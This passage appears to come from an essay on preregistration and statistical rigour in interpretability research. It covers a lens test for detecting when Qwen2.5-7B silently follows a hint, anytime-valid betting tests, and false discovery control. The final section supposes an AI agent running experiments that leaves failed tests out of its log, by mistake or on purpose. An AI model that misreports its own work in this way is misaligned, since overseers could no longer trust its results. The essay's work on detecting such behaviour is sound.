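One informal result resembles the example of the 40 transcripts. The Jacobian lens, a technique from Anthropic, estimates which words a model's activations make it more likely to write later. In an online comment, a researcher reported a registered test of whether the lens could detect when Qwen2.5-7B silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on held-out data, compared with 0.690 for a classifier based on word counts. The 0.056 lead was smaller than the registered margin, so the researcher concluded that the test had not shown the lens to be better than reading the transcript.

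The researcher also ran a control on versions of the prompts without hints, using the labels from the hinted versions. The lens scored 0.591, which the researcher describes as chance. But the interval was 0.532 to 0.659, and if these figures are AUROCs, the whole interval is above chance, which is 0.5. One possible reason is that each control prompt contains the same question as its hinted version, and some questions may make a model more likely to follow a hint.

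The comment gives neither the metric nor the method used to choose any cut-off. If the figures are accuracies at a cut-off chosen on the same data, a score of 0.591 could still be due to chance. The comment is a useful lead, but much weaker evidence than a paper that includes its plan and scores.

### What a handful of studies can show

The main registered prediction failed in three of the five studies, and the other two had mixed results. Ordinary psychology papers, by contrast, have a 96 per cent success rate. The five studies at least show that some interpretability researchers publish their failures when a plan makes them hard to hide.

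These five studies don't show that registration caused the failures or improved the research. The sample is very small, and the researchers chose to register, so they may differ from other researchers in the same ways as those who write registered reports. A surprising reversal is also easier to publish than a dull null result, so there may be registered studies that nobody has written up. Most of the experiments used small models, so the findings may not hold for larger ones.

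There seems to be no published comparison of registered and unregistered interpretability studies, though making one would take fairly few resources. Someone could pick 50 registered and 50 unregistered papers on similar topics, rerun each paper's main test on new data, and compare how much the effects shrink in each group. This would be more informative than counting positive results.

### What to do when a plan goes wrong

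In all five studies, something in the plan failed or needed to change. The right response depends mostly on what the researcher had already seen:

| Situation | What the researcher should do | What the new result is |
|---|---|---|
| An error turns up before any test data | Write a dated amendment and seal the plan again | Confirmatory |
| A result suggests another experiment | Keep the old verdict and register the new experiment before its data exist | Confirmatory for the new experiment only |
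| An error turns up after the result it affects | Report the registered analysis first, then the corrected one | Exploratory |
| The registered analysis is impossible | Report no verdict and write a separate plan for any new question | An answer to the new question only |

An amendment needs the same record as a resealed file, along with the reason for the change. Writing "amended before analysis" is not enough, because the researcher might already have seen a closely related result. If it is unclear whether a change came too late, the safest choice is to call the result descriptive, as Xu and Chen did when their hashes were missing.

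A researcher who runs a new test on new data still has to report the first failure. Suppose the probe at layer 12 fails with an AUROC of 0.58. The researcher then searches the same 40 transcripts, finds 0.69 at layer 19, and registers a new test of layer 19 on 40 new transcripts. That test is valid by itself, but the paper has to report both attempts, as with repeated batches, because two attempts give useless probes a 9.8 per cent chance of at least one pass. A researcher who expects to need a second attempt can also allow a 2.5 per cent chance of a false pass in each, which raises the success threshold from 0.65 to about 0.68.

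### Tests that allow a researcher to keep looking

Li and Sreedhar ruled out adding training runs after reading a verdict. Without such a rule, a researcher can keep adding data until a prediction passes, and with an ordinary test even a useless probe will pass eventually. The disadvantage is that an unclear result stays unclear, even when more data would be easy to collect.

An anytime-valid test solves this problem by keeping the chance of a false pass below 5 per cent however often the researcher looks. Asiaee (2026) has proposed tests of this kind for causal claims about circuits. The idea is easiest to understand as a bet, and for the hint probe it could work like this:

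1. Start with 1 point.
2. Collect a new pair of transcripts, one positive and one negative.
3. If the probe scores the positive higher, multiply the points by 1.5. Otherwise, multiply them by 0.5.
4. Repeat for as long as you like, and count the probe as successful if the points ever reach 20.

A useless probe is right half the time, so on average its points stay the same from one pair to the next. Its chance of ever reaching 20 points is therefore at most 1/20, by Ville's inequality. If the probe ranks 8 of the first 10 pairs correctly, it has 1.5⁸ × 0.5² ≈ 6.4 points, and the researcher can continue testing. With 13 correct out of 16, it has about 24 points and passes.

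A probe with a true AUROC of 0.75 would need about 24 pairs on average, or 48 transcripts, which is close to the 40 in the fixed test, but an unlucky run could take far longer. The researcher can change the size of the bet between pairs, as long as they fix each bet before scoring its pair.

The same approach can handle a search across layers. The researcher divides the single point they start with equally among 30 layers, and any layer whose share grows to 20 points passes. A share therefore has to grow by a factor of 600, which would take the good probe about 50 pairs. This works even if the layers aren't independent.

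A test of a claim about a circuit could use a new prompt in each round and compare patching the proposed component with patching a random one. A round supports the claim if patching the proposed component restores more of the behaviour. The researcher still has to fix the component and the measure of behaviour in advance, because only the amount of data is flexible.

### When an AI agent runs the tests

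AI agents that run experiments create a different problem, because researchers may not know in advance how many hypotheses the agents will test. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 autoencoder features, of which 50 really have the effect it is looking for. If each test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of reporting one that isn't there, the agent will find about 40 real effects and 48 false ones, so more than half of its discoveries will be wrong.

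The false discovery rate is the expected share of discoveries that are false. Some procedures can control it while the list of tests is still growing. One of them, called LOND, makes the pass mark stricter with each test but relaxes it after each discovery. For an overall rate of 5 per cent, test number t could have to reach a p-value below:

0.05 × (6/π²) / t² × (1 + number of discoveries so far)

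The first test needs a p-value below 0.03. The tenth needs one below 0.0003 if the agent has made no discoveries, or below 0.0015 if it has made four. An agent that tests its most promising ideas first will therefore find more. The guarantee assumes that the tests are independent, which is doubtful when they all use the same transcripts. A version that replaces p-values with points from anytime-valid tests doesn't need that assumption.

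This all depends on counting every test. If an agent tries 100 features and records only the best ten, the formula will use the wrong value of t, and the pass marks will be far too lenient. Asking the agent to keep an honest log offers little protection, because it could leave out failures by mistake or on purpose. It is safer for a separate program to hold the answer key and return a result only after the agent has registered its hypothesis and analysis.
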